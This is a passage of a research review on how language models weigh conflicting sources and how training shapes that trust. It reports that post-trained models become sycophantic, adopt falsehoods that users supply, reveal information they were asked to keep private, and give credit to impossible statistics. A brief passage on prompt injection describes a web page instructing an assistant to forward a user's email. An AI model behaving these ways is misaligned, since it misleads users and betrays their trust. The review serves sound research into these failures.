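In this formula, $a$ is the analyst's figure, $o$ is the average of the other sources and $m$ is the model's answer. If the others average 46%, the analyst says 75% and the model answers 65%, then $w$ is 0.66.

When the analyst was the only dissenter, describing a sensible method greatly increased their influence. Adding valid statistics increased it further, and adding impossible statistics instead produced about 74% of that further increase. When the researchers asked only which source the models would rely on most, the models chose the analyst 76 to 100% of the time with impossible statistics, compared with 7 to 36% for a bare claim. This suggests that the precise numbers were not simply pulling the estimates toward them. The models gave much less credit to jargon that did not suit the problem, so technical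 language alone was not enough.

Pradhan and Goley argue that impossible statistics should count for no more than having no statistics. A calibrated reader would go further and trust the analysis less than its method alone would justify, because impossible figures show that the analyst made a serious mistake or invented something.

The 74% is an average over three topics with very different results, which the table shows for Claude Opus 4.5. Influence means the analyst's share of the four sources' total effect on the estimate, averaged over many patterns of agreement. If the model weighted all four sources equally, the analyst's influence would be 25%.

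| Topic | Identified the flaw in isolation | Influence with method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Advertising returns | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Disease prevalence | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

On customer retention, where the flaw was easiest to see, the impossible interval gave the analyst no extra influence, and essentially the same was true for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4. On advertising, no model identified the flaw more than 23% of the time even in isolation, so the models mostly couldn't recognize it in order to discount it. The disease results are the strongest evidence that a model can detect a flaw but fail to take it into account. Opus nearly always identified the impossible correlation in isolation, but in the chat that correlation gave the analyst more influence than a valid one.

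The isolation test changed the task as well as the number of sources. Its prompt told the models to act as statistical reviewers and look for problems. All six also criticized every valid claim they were shown. A model that finds a flaw when asked to look for one may not look for it when asked for an estimate, even with no other source present.

Sometimes the models noticed the flaw in the chat and relied on the analyst anyway. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval "suspicious" but decided to give the analysis "significant weight". The five models whose reasoning Pradhan and Goley could read questioned the interval in 12 to 29% of cases on customer retention, but still endorsed the analyst in roughly half to three-quarters of those.

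The researchers also tested whether Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 represented the flaw internally. They trained simple classifiers on the models' activations for one topic and tested them on another. When the claim appeared alone, the classifiers separated valid from impossible statistics with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. In the chat, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56. The models may therefore not have represented the flaw clearly while combining sources, although the classifiers could have missed a more complex signal.

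Disclosing a conflict of interest, one of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, changed the analyst's weight by only about 0.02. This was a weak test because some of the disclosures also sounded like credentials. For example, one epidemiologist mentioned that the same model had predicted an earlier surge before the state's own surveillance did.

A general instruction to think critically had little effect on the weight the models gave to impossible statistics. When Pradhan and Goley gave the models a checklist of the kinds of flaw to look for, the analyst's weight in Opus's estimates fell from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones. The checklist seems to have helped the models tell the two apart, although Pradhan and Goley describe the effect of such prompts as blanket scepticism. It widened the gap in weight between valid and impossible statistics in all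 six models, from at most 0.10 to between 0.11 and 0.28, and in three of them it increased the weight of valid statistics. But users would rarely know which flaws to list.

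## What changes between the base model and the finished assistant?

Researchers can find out which stage of training produced a habit by asking a model the same questions before and after that stage. Many companies release only a base model and a finished assistant, so comparing the two shows the combined effect of all post-training. The developers of OLMo and Tülu also release the versions saved after each stage, so researchers can measure what preference training alone changed.

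### False documents from the user

*Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (Han, Jang and colleagues, 2025) compares the base and released versions of four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It uses 1,464 multiple-choice questions, each with a paragraph arguing for a wrong option. One paragraph argues that Virginia was the first US state because the English founded Jamestown there in 1607, though the right answer is Delaware. The *misinformation susceptibility rate* is how often a model switches to the paragraph's wrong answer on questions it answers correctly from memory.

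The paragraph was in either a user message or an earlier assistant message. The table gives the rates for 489 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches.

| Model | From the user: base | From the user: released | From the assistant: base | From the assistant: released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52.3% | 77.3% | 66.4% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.7% | 92.4% | 65.9% | 88.2% |
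| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.6% | 84.6% | 78.7% | 86.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.6% | 84.3% | 62.4% | 82.9% |

After post-training, all four models were more likely to adopt a falsehood from the user on all three sets of questions. Every base model followed the assistant's message more often than the user's. After post-training, three of the four followed the user's message more often than the assistant's, and in the fourth, Qwen2.5, the gap shrank from 10 points to about one.

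But three of the models also became more susceptible to falsehoods in the assistant's message. In those models, about half to two-thirds of the increase in susceptibility to falsehoods in the user's message would have happened regardless of who supplied the document. The layout of the prompt also mattered. When Han and colleagues moved the paragraph out of the question and into a separate message from the same user, the released Mistral model's rate rose by an average of 22 points.

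The models followed the document partly because they were instructed to choose the correct answer "based on the document", which a model trained to follow instructions should do more often. When Han and colleagues told the models to use their own knowledge if the document seemed wrong, GPT-4o's average rate of following the document on these questions fell by 69% and GPT-4o mini's by 20%, but the open models' rates hardly changed. Obedience therefore explains much of GPT-4o's behaviour.

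This comparison does not show which stage of training caused the change. Han and colleagues attribute it to instruction tuning, but companies chose how to train the released models, and the researchers had no details of that training. The base models also had no built-in conversation format, so the researchers had to make one up.

### A user's opinion against a document

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested 27 models on common-sense questions and school arithmetic. Before each question, the prompt could state an answer and attribute it to the user ("The answer is bank, I assume") or to documents ("The answer is bank, documents say"). The researchers defined two measures, which can be called resistance and acceptance:

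$$\text{resistance} = P(\text{keeps its answer} \mid \text{its answer was right and the claim is wrong})$$

$$\text{acceptance} = P(\text{adopts the claim} \mid \text{its answer was wrong and the claim is right})$$

"Its answer" means the answer the model gives when the prompt contains no claim. A model that accepted every claim would score 0 on resistance and 1 on acceptance, so good judgment requires high scores on both. The table gives averages for the Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models.

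| Measure | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance, arithmetic | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Resistance, common sense | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Acceptance, arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Acceptance, common sense | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Li, Chu and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches models to check their work, which helps most in arithmetic. However, the post-trained averages include Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering, which no base model did. The post-trained Qwen3-8B can answer with or without written reasoning. With the same parameters, its resistance across both kinds of question was 0.45 with reasoning and 0.18 without it.

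Reasoning also raised this model's accuracy from 50% to 95% on arithmetic questions that came with no claim. A model that has worked out the sum has good reason to ignore a wrong answer, whoever gives it. Much of the rise from 0.16 to 0.42 may therefore come from the models getting better at arithmetic rather than at judging sources. The fall in acceptance is also hard to interpret, because a reasoning model gets few of these questions wrong, and those few may be unusual.

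The researchers also estimated how much a correct claim from each source raised the odds of a right answer, then divided the figure for users by the figure for documents. A ratio below 1 means documents had more influence than users. Post-training lowered the ratio from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama models and from 0.95 to 0.84 in the Qwen3 models.

The wording may explain part of the preference for documents. On common-sense questions, users "assume" or "reckon" while documents "state" or "indicate", and a hedged claim deserves less weight. When the claims were longer and included details from the question, the ratio averaged close to 1. Post-training still lowered it slightly for both kinds of claim in the Qwen3 models.

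These results and those of Han and colleagues could both hold, though they seem to conflict, because the two experiments varied different things. Han and colleagues always used a document and varied who supplied it. Li, Chu and colleagues put every claim in the user's message and varied whether it was presented as the user's opinion or as coming from a document. Post-training could make a model attend more to the user's messages and also make it trust a document in those messages more than the user's opinion. Like the earlier comparison, this one measures the combined effect of all post-training.

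### Professors, users and unreliable strangers

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing trust in reliable sources. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the truth. The experimenters suggested an answer to a question and attributed it to a professor, to the user or to a stranger whom the prompt described as unreliable. They compared the effect of each suggestion with the effect of merely mentioning the answer.

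In the base models, a suggestion from the unreliable stranger had about the same effect as a mention. A suggestion from the professor or the user had an effect about one logit larger. A logit is a unit of log-odds, so one extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Post-training added a small discount for the unreliable stranger in every family of models, and in the Tülu 3 checkpoints this discount grew from stage to stage. The change in credit for the professor and the user depended on the developer's methods. In OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, credit for both rose to between two and four logits above a mention. In the models built on Llama 3.1, it ended roughly where it was in the base model.

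Under the formula for questions with several possible answers, a calibrated model would give this much credit, two to four logits on a four-option question, to a source that is right about 71 to 95% of the time. That accuracy is plausible for a professor but generous for someone who had to ask the question. Credit rose for the user as well as the professor, so the models had not simply become better at recognizing expertise.

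### Preference training and agreement with the user

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) isolates the effect of DPO in OLMo 3 7B. The rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled between the instruction-tuned checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint, and the increase persisted through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The way the developers made the preference data doesn't obviously explain this. For 125,000 pairs, they took the preferred answer from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion, without comparing the two answers. For another 125,000 pairs, a GPT model judged the answers. Training on only the unjudged pairs produced more agreement with users than training on only the judged ones. No judge had rewarded agreement in the unjudged pairs, so OLMo presumably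 learned it from some difference between the two Qwen models' answers. Parikh similarly found that DPO can change which brands a model recommends even when the data barely mention them.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes how much preference data is to blame for sycophancy. It measures how far training examples lean toward a direction in the model's activations associated with sycophancy. In OLMo 3 7B, the preference data leaned twice as far as the instruction-tuning data (0.062 against 0.031), but the model was trained on about 17 instruction-tuning examples for every preference pair. In Tülu 3 8B, both kinds of data leaned only slightly, at 0.011 and 0.007.

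The amount of data used in each stage is not enough to determine how much that stage changed the model. For OLMo 3, the doubling after DPO is stronger evidence because it is a change in the model's behavior. The Tülu figures are a reason not to assume that all preference data has this effect.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) finds that instruction tuning and DPO both contribute to the finished model's pattern of sycophantic weaknesses. The paper scores how closely the pattern at each stage resembles the final one. For OLMo 3 7B Instruct on factual questions, the base model scored 0.02 to 0.30 on four versions of the measure, the instruction-tuned checkpoint 0.31 to 0.79, and the DPO checkpoint 0.88 to 0.97. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the score was only about 0.3 after instruction tuning and rose to about 0.95 after DPO. Later checkpoints should resemble the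 finished model more in any case, because each stage starts from the one before. The base models' low scores are more informative, since they suggest that most of the pattern emerged during post-training.

In an earlier experiment, *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) traced most of the change to the first stage of training. They trained Llama 7B and three Pythia models on Anthropic's collection of conversations with preference labels. They first tuned each model to produce the preferred answers, then continued with either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model.

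Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25%, mostly in the first stage. The share of stereotyped statements that the models agreed with rose from under 0.4 to over 0.8, also mostly in the first stage. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju suggest that the models had learned to agree with users, though a general habit of answering yes would have the same effect. The models also became more likely to reveal information that the user had just asked them to keep private, and the second stage contributed most to this increase.

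This design separates instruction tuning from preference training, but people's preference labels determined which answers the models imitated in the first and which they compared in the second. An assistant can therefore learn labellers' habits before DPO or PPO begins.

### The look of rigour, stage by stage

Pradhan and Goley tested four successive OLMo 3 checkpoints on their chats about conflicting estimates. The figures below are differences in the analyst's weight $w$ when the analyst was the only dissenter, averaged over the three topics.

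| Checkpoint | Sound analysis compared with a bare claim | Suitable compared with unsuitable method | Valid compared with impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Reinforcement learning, version 3.0 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Reinforcement learning, version 3.1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.06 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that post-training reinforces the models' reliance on the appearance of rigour without teaching them to check numbers. They write that the ability to tell suitable from unsuitable methods improved at every stage, but in their figures it dipped at DPO, the preference-training stage. The credit the model gave a sound-looking analysis also dropped at that stage, by 0.11, well beyond the margin of error. In this model, preference training slightly weakened the response to rigorous presentation, and reinforcement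 learning then strengthened it.

They also suggest that models may learn from human preferences to reward the appearance of rigour. The DPO stage does not support this idea, but it is not a good test because OLMo 3's preference pairs came largely from other models, not human labellers.

Part of the later increase is an improvement, because an unsuitable method deserves less weight than a suitable one, and that gap grew by 0.17 between the first checkpoint and the last. The last column shows the failure. After every stage of training, impossible statistics lowered the weight given to the analyst by at most 0.06, while presenting a sound analysis raised it by 0.50 or more.

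Pradhan and Goley did not test the base model, so instruction tuning may have created the initial 0.61 or preserved it. They suggest that the habit comes from published text, where technical language usually accompanies good work. Published statistics are also nearly always consistent with each other, so checking them rarely helps a model predict such text.

### How reinforcement learning changes the weight of evidence

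Reinforcement learning can also change how a model weighs what it learned in pretraining against what it observes. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this with small models that they trained from scratch on nine million text games. In one game, a key opens a chest 80% of the time. In a fraction $v$ of games, however, the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After $k$ failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

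$$\pi(k) = \frac{v}{v + (1-v)\,0.2^k}$$

If $v$ is 0.05, this probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. With one attempt left, the hammer wins with probability $\pi$ and the key with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$, so the player should switch to the hammer once $\pi$ exceeds 0.44, which happens after the second failure.

The base models' choices matched these probabilities almost exactly. They gave the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only winning, the figures became 10% and 77%. The models made better choices, but their probabilities no longer matched the evidence, because the reward didn't depend on accurate beliefs. Rewarding only correct answers to factual questions could damage a model's calibration about sources in the same way.

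This kind of training can reinforce only behaviour that the model already shows. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. If one attempt switches to the hammer and wins with probability $q$, a group of $N$ attempts contains at least one such win with probability

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

Adding these probabilities over all the groups gives the expected number of successful groups. A training run had an even chance of learning to switch when this number was about 35.

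None of 90 runs learned the switch when it appeared in at most one of every 232 relevant decisions in the pretraining games. Training reduced the small probability that the base model assigned to the hammer by a quarter to a half. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the one-in-232 rate.

These models had at most 85 million parameters, and their evidence came from failed tools, not testimony. In a preliminary test of four OLMo 3 7B checkpoints, the researchers found that post-training made the model abandon a familiar tool more readily after one failure. But even the finished model could not play whole games reliably, so they could not repeat the training experiment on it.

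If the result carries over to sources, an assistant that sometimes notices when forty posts share one origin could learn to do so routinely. The same training could make an assistant that almost never notices do so even less often.

### Teaching or bringing out?

Post-training could teach a model whom to obey and how to sound. It could also bring out knowledge about which sources are reliable that the base model already had but rarely used, as Lambert's general view of post-training would suggest.

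The results about users favour the view that post-training teaches models which sources to trust. Users did not become more reliable between OLMo 3's instruction-tuned and DPO checkpoints, yet the model's agreement with them more than doubled. The credit users received also grew a lot in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but hardly at all in the Llama 3.1 models. If post-training only brought out what base models had already learned about people who ask questions, different developers' methods should have had more similar effects.

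The better explanation for the unreliable stranger is that post-training brought out what the base model had already learned. The prompt described the stranger as unreliable, and a base model has almost certainly learned what that means, so post-training only had to make the model act on it. Base models already gave the professor more credit than the stranger, and post-training mostly changed the size of the gap. The game experiment shows one way this could happen, since reinforcement learning strengthened the base models' existing response to evidence.

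The professor's extra credit fits either explanation. Post-training might have taught the model to use what it had already learned about expertise, or to defer to anyone who sounds important. Researchers could distinguish these by asking each checkpoint which source is more reliable and separately testing which source it follows. If post-training brings out existing knowledge, the model should follow the better source more often without becoming much better at identifying it. Zhang and colleagues ran both tests on finished models, but nobody seems to have run them on a base model and its later checkpoints.

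Several of these comparisons isolate preference training, and they show that DPO can make models agree with users more and can slightly reduce the influence of a rigorous-looking analysis. None of them tests models just before and just after preference training while varying both a source's track record and the number of copies of a claim, so they don't show whether preference training makes models weigh reliability more heavily than repetition.

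## Can training make trust follow reliability?

Training a model to trust reliable sources requires a training signal that depends on reliability. Most signals researchers have tried depend on something else, such as the model's earlier answers or a label attached to each document. The training must also carry over to unfamiliar sources, because a memorized list of good and bad sources won't include new websites.

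### Training a model to ignore repeated text

Schuster and colleagues tried to remove repetition bias from Gemma 3 4B. They made two copies of the model, a *teacher* that stayed frozen and a *student* they trained by adjusting a small set of added parameters. Each training example was a pair of prompts. The first, $U$, showed two conflicting tables with named sources. The second, $R$, showed the same tables with one repeated.

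The teacher answered only $U$. The student answered both prompts, and training pushed both of its answers toward the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\,D\big(T(U)\,\|\,S(U)\big) + 0.8\,D\big(T(U)\,\|\,S(R)\big)$$

$T$ and $S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the two possible answers. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. If the teacher gives one answer a probability of $t$ and the student gives it $s$, then

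$$D = t\ln\frac{t}{s} + (1-t)\ln\frac{1-t}{1-s}$$

Suppose the teacher gives the civil registry's date a probability of 0.7. The student gives the same probability when nothing is repeated, but only 0.4 when the social media table appears twice. The first term is then zero and the second divergence is 0.18, so the loss is about 0.15. Training reduces the loss by moving the student's 0.4 back toward 0.7. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers from drifting, and the researchers finished with 200 more steps on that term alone.

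The training conflicts involved 12 fictional entities, with newspapers and private individuals as the sources. The test used 361 other entities, with government agencies and social media accounts as the sources. The figures below are in percentage points, averaged over seven training runs. The trained model also received a prompt asking it to consider the sources' credibility.

| Conflict | Preference for the agency: before | After | Effect of repetition: before | After |
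|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency against no source | 29.6 | 21.5 | 45.9 | 9.6 |
| Agency against social media | 3.4 | 9.1 | 33.2 | 7.2 |

Repetition bias fell by 79.2% in the first conflict and 78.3% in the second. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference in the first conflict, and its preference for the agency grew in the second. The effect of training therefore carried over to kinds of source absent from training, although the tables and questions kept the same format.

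The training taught the model to ignore an extra copy, not to trust a better source. The training target is whatever the teacher already believed, and the facts are fictional, so no answer is true. If the teacher had preferred anonymous accounts to registries, the same method would have preserved that preference.

The student may also have learned to ignore too much. After training, a second account with its own identical table had an effect more like that of a second name on one table. This is correct if the second account copied the first, but no training example included a second source that deserved extra weight. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that simply deleting duplicate tables would have worked in their experiment. On the web, copies are harder to find, and deleting them without regard to their sources could remove useful information.

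### Training a model to follow credibility labels

Another approach is to tell the model how credible each document is and train it to use that information. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, call this *credibility-aware generation*. They collected about 15,000 training examples with retrieved text. A search program scored how well each document or sentence matched the question, and they converted the scores into high, medium or low credibility labels. They gave GPT-3.5 the correct answers and had it write explanations that took the labels into account. They then tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models to produce those explanations.

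In training, "high credibility" therefore meant only "relevant to the question". The reliability of sources entered in the tests, where the general rule for a document's label was

$$\text{credibility} = \min\big(\max(R - \lfloor T/h \rfloor,\, 1),\; S\big)$$

$R$ is the document's relevance on a scale from 1 to 3, $T$ is its age, $h$ is the age at which it loses a level, and $S$ is the reliability of its source. Because the formula takes the minimum, a recent and relevant article from an unreliable source still gets the lowest label.

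One test had 480 questions from news quizzes, each with a real article and several fabricated ones that supported a wrong answer. When three-quarters of the articles were fabricated, the trained Llama 2 7B answered 44% of the questions correctly, compared with 21% for the original model with the same labels in its prompt. But a control model, tuned on the same questions without the labels or explanations, reached 38%, so most of the improvement came from ordinary tuning. The labels seem to have helped more on questions about changing news, where they reflected the articles' relevance and age. The trained model scored 83% on those questions and the control scored 59%.

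A model that follows labels can handle any new source if someone labels it correctly. In the news test, the experimenters knew which articles were fabricated because they had made them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that assessing credibility is a crucial problem and leave it for later work. A model trained this way could also follow a false label, much as Jia and Wu's models followed a misplaced reward tag.

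Su and colleagues worried that trust labels could be false, so they instead trained their fact-checking models not to rely on them. Each training claim appeared twice, once with its original trust labels and once with "high" and "low" swapped, and the correct verdict was the same both times. The labels could not help the model earn its reward, much as a shop's name could not help in the balanced preference pairs of Song and colleagues.

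In the 4-billion-parameter model, this lowered the share of confident verdicts that changed with the labels, from 8.9% to 7.8%. The benefit carried over to a test with the labels removed. The model still became less confident when its sources became less trusted. But it switched between "supports" and "refutes" no less often than before, and in the 8-billion-parameter model the method had no detectable benefit.

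This is a reasonable safeguard if an attacker can change the labels. But if the labels are accurate, it trains a model to ignore evidence about which of two conflicting claims is true.

### Why rewards for correct answers could teach reliability

A reward for correct answers can teach a model about sources without any labels. Suppose a registry and a newspaper disagree about many birthdays, and one of them is right each time. The registry is right in a share $r$ of these cases, and the model follows it with probability $p$. If each correct answer earns one point, the average reward is

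$$J(p) = rp + (1-r)(1-p)$$

The slope of this line is $2r-1$, which is positive whenever the registry is right more than half the time. Training therefore makes the model more likely to follow the registry. At $r = 0.9$, a model that always follows the registry earns 0.9 points per question, while one that chooses at random earns 0.5. If training covers many registries and newspapers, and the registries are right more often, the model could also learn to favour a registry it has never seen.

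Training can make trust follow reliability only if the training questions contain conflicts that the model cannot settle from memory. Conflicts may be common enough. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that a quarter of open-domain questions retrieve contradictory evidence, even when the question is unambiguous.

Source names must also predict which claim is true, not just which answer earns the reward. In the data that Su and colleagues used, every claim with a low-trust source was false, so a model could have learned to answer "refutes" whenever it saw such a source. To teach reliability, the data would need low-trust sources to be wrong more often both when they support a claim and when they attack it.

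Even with ideal data, this reward teaches a model whom to follow and not how much to trust them. The slope is positive at $r = 0.55$ as well as at $r = 0.99$, so in both cases the best policy is to follow the registry every time. A different reward could teach the difference. Suppose the model states a probability $q$ that the registry is right and earns

$$1 - (q - o)^2$$

where $o$ is 1 if the registry turns out to be right and 0 if it does not. The average reward is highest when $q = r$, so the model would do best to say 0.55 in one case and 0.99 in the other. This still requires questions with known answers.

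### Keeping the scores outside the model

Some systems learn about sources without changing the language model. They keep a score for each source and use it to decide which documents the model reads first. Such a score can easily stop measuring reliability, as these systems' update rules show.

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives each type of source a weight between 0.1 and 1. After each query, the weight rises by 0.015 if the type suits the question, falls by 0.025 if the document is adversarial, and otherwise falls by 0.005. If a type suits every question, its weight will tend to rise as long as fewer than 37.5% of its documents are adversarial. A type with 1% adversarial documents and one with 30% would therefore both drift toward the maximum weight. The feedback came from an answer key, and the paper warns that the results are not evidence of learning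 that could work in practice.

*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) uses feedback from users to score sources. A source's score rises when it contributes to a correct answer and falls when it contributes to an error, and the change is larger when its documents mattered more to the answer.

A running total like this favours sources that the system uses often. If each correct answer added one point and each error subtracted one, a source with 60 correct answers and 40 errors would score 20, while a source with nine correct answers and one error would score only 8, even though 90% of its answers were correct, compared with 60% for the first source. The feedback also depends on users knowing the right answer, and people who look up a birthday usually don't know it.

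### Rewards for agreeing with the documents

A developer without an answer key can reward a model for agreeing with the documents it is given. This discourages the model from making things up, but it makes the model more reliable only if the documents are reliable.

EvidenceRL, the method of Tamo and colleagues, rewards a model for correct answers and for reasoning that agrees with the evidence. A separate program scores the reasoning against each piece of evidence. The score, which ranges from −1 to 1, is the estimated probability that the evidence supports the reasoning minus the estimated probability that the evidence contradicts it. The method keeps only the score furthest from zero, rescales it to lie between 0 and 1, doubles it, and adds one point if the answer is correct.

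Suppose a model trained this way receives one social media post and the registry entry about the town councillor, and the post states its date slightly more plainly. The scores might be as follows.

| Answer | Score from the post | Score from the registry | Score kept | Agreement reward | Correctness reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March (wrong) | 0.95 | −0.90 | 0.95 | 1.95 | 0 | 1.95 |
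| 21 March (right) | −0.90 − 0.05 = −0.95 | 0.90 | −0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 |

The wrong answer gets a higher reward, even though the reward includes a check against the right answer. The reward does not depend on who wrote either document.

Tamo and colleagues did not design their method for such conflicts. They used patient records, medical references and legal passages, where agreeing with the evidence is a sensible goal. On bar exam questions, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers that the evidence supported rose from 33% to 68%. If someone has already checked the documents, a model can learn to rely on them without learning to tell reliable documents from unreliable ones.

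Liu and colleagues address another weakness of agreement. Many existing measures count a claim as supported if any document supports it, so both of the councillor's birthdays would pass. Their alternative compares each claim with every document and calculates

$$\frac{|D^-|}{|D^+| + |D^-|}$$

where $|D^+|$ is the number of documents that support the claim and $|D^-|$ the number that contradict it. Lower scores are better. With forty posts and one registry entry, 12 March scores 0.02 and 21 March scores 0.98. An answer that reports both dates could score 0, because a document that supports part of a claim counts as supporting it.

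As a training reward, this measure would encourage a model to mention disagreement, which is useful. But if the model had to choose one date, the reward would favour the date given by most sources, counting copies as separate sources.

### Rewarding independent evidence

In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a reward that accounts for copying. They began with 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, all of which had passed a correctness check. In 85 of them, the cited pages did not come from at least two independent origins. Another 32 ignored a conflict in the search results. A reward based only on correctness would have given all of these answers full marks.

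Their reward model makes a series of checks and stops at the first failure:

1. Does the main claim cite a relevant document?
2. Do at least two cited sources support it?
3. Do those sources have independent origins?
4. If the sources conflict, does the answer acknowledge it?
5. Does the answer say which source holds which view? If there is no conflict, does it avoid claiming more or less than the sources do?
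6. Does it resolve any conflict by weighing the sources' authority, how recent they are, and whether they are consistent?

An answer that fails at step $y$ gets the label $y$, one that passes every step gets 7, and the reward is $(y-1)/6$.

Ordinary search results provided too few examples of the later steps. One collection had 2,636 examples of the first check but only 72 in which the answer had to attribute a conflict to its sources. To create the missing cases, the researchers added documents to real search results where necessary and rewrote the answers. Reward models trained on these constructed examples were 13 to 20 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the same amount of natural data.

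The researchers then used the reward to train Qwen3-8B, which wrote answers from fixed search results. An independent model judged its answers to 512 questions before and after training, and the average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19.

Much of this gain came from better citation habits. The number of answers that failed the first check fell from 186 to 20. Among answers that reached the third check, the share with independent sources rose less, from 57% to 65%. Some of the remaining failures were unavoidable, because an honest answer cannot pass that check if all the supporting documents share one origin.

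Of these methods, this is still the closest to teaching a model that forty copies of a document are not forty independent sources. It is less informative about reliability because each document comes with an authority level, so the model learns to use someone else's rating instead of estimating one. The reward also does not measure whether the answer is true. If the reward model fails to detect that pages are copies, training will encourage the assistant to present them as independent.

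### Stating the rule in the prompt

Zhang and colleagues changed how models used track records without training them. They gave the models the relevant facts, listed by source, and then added the general rule for weighing evidence described earlier. Under the rule, repeated reports based on the same evidence also did not count as independent support. The rule did not name any source or favour either answer.

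Adding the rule increased the effect of swapping two observers' track records from 25 to 64 percentage points in Qwen3.5-27B (a gain of 39.2) and from 18 to 65 points in Qwen3.6-27B (a gain of 47.2). Organizing the facts by source instead of giving them in prose had made little difference.

The rule did not work for every model or every kind of evidence. Qwen3.5-9B still ignored track records, but the effect of separate observations instead of one shared observation rose from 36 to 58 points. Qwen3.5-27B overreacted to repetition. With the original prompt, repeating a report moved its choices by about one point. With the list and the rule, repetition moved them 17 points away from the repeated claim, although repeating a claim is not evidence against it.

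Stating a rule can also backfire. When Su and colleagues told models that trust labels should not determine the verdict, the share of confident verdicts that changed with the labels rose from 8.9% to 20.0% in their trained 4-billion-parameter model. The same prompt advised models to ask for more evidence when all their sources were weak, and most of the changes were to or from "not enough information".

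A developer could try to make the benefit of a good rule permanent by adapting the method of Schuster and colleagues. Only the teacher would receive the rule, and training would push the student's answers toward the teacher's. Because the rule concerns sources' records and independence, not their names, it should apply equally well to new sources. But a rule to consider reliability does not specify how much weight to give a record of seven correct reports in eight.

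### What developers' written guidance covers

Developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes the first version of the Model Spec, which said that quoted text, attached files and tool outputs contain untrusted data by default. A model had to treat any instructions in them as information, not as orders.

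That rule protects users when a web page contains instructions for an assistant to forward their email, but it doesn't determine whether the assistant should believe the page's claims. A registry entry and an anonymous post can both appear in search results. Neither has the authority to instruct the assistant, but the registry entry is much more likely to list a person's correct birthday.

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its models, plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic adds that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. Only tests can show whether a model follows such guidance. OpenAI had published its Model Spec well before it released GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol, yet in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 hardly used the observers' track records, while GPT-6 Sol always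 followed them.

### Who decides which sources are reliable?

Training a model to trust reliable sources seems to require someone to decide which sources are reliable. For example, Su and colleagues took their trust labels from a hand-made list of about 150 websites, rules based on the endings of web addresses, and ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. A company that trained a popular assistant on such labels could influence what many people believe, and any mistake in the labels would affect all of them at once.

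Schuster and colleagues write that no ranking of sources is right in every context. They consider trust in institutions generally good, but note that lobbyists can capture institutions and that marginalized people can be more credible than institutions. If a prison service and a former prisoner disagree about how guards treat inmates, a rule that always favours government agencies will favour the prison service, even though it has more to hide.

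One reply is that developers cannot avoid choosing which sources a model should trust. Models already prefer some sources to others before anyone tries to correct them, and leaving those preferences alone is also a choice. For example, the repetition remedy does not specify which sources deserve trust, but it preserves the teacher's existing ranking of them.

Another reply is to let more people take part. OpenAI ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. The studies led to some changes in the Model Spec, but OpenAI says they do not yet reflect broad perspectives. The crowd in Pennycook and Rand's study judged news outlets well, but it distrusted unfamiliar names, which would count against a small registry.

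The most convincing reply is to base trust on sources' track records instead of a fixed list. The model would trust a registry more if it had been right about birthdays that someone had checked. Somebody still has to choose the questions and verify the answers, but outsiders can inspect and challenge those choices more easily than a general rating of a source's reputation. The model could also lower its trust when a source's record gets worse, which a list would not allow.

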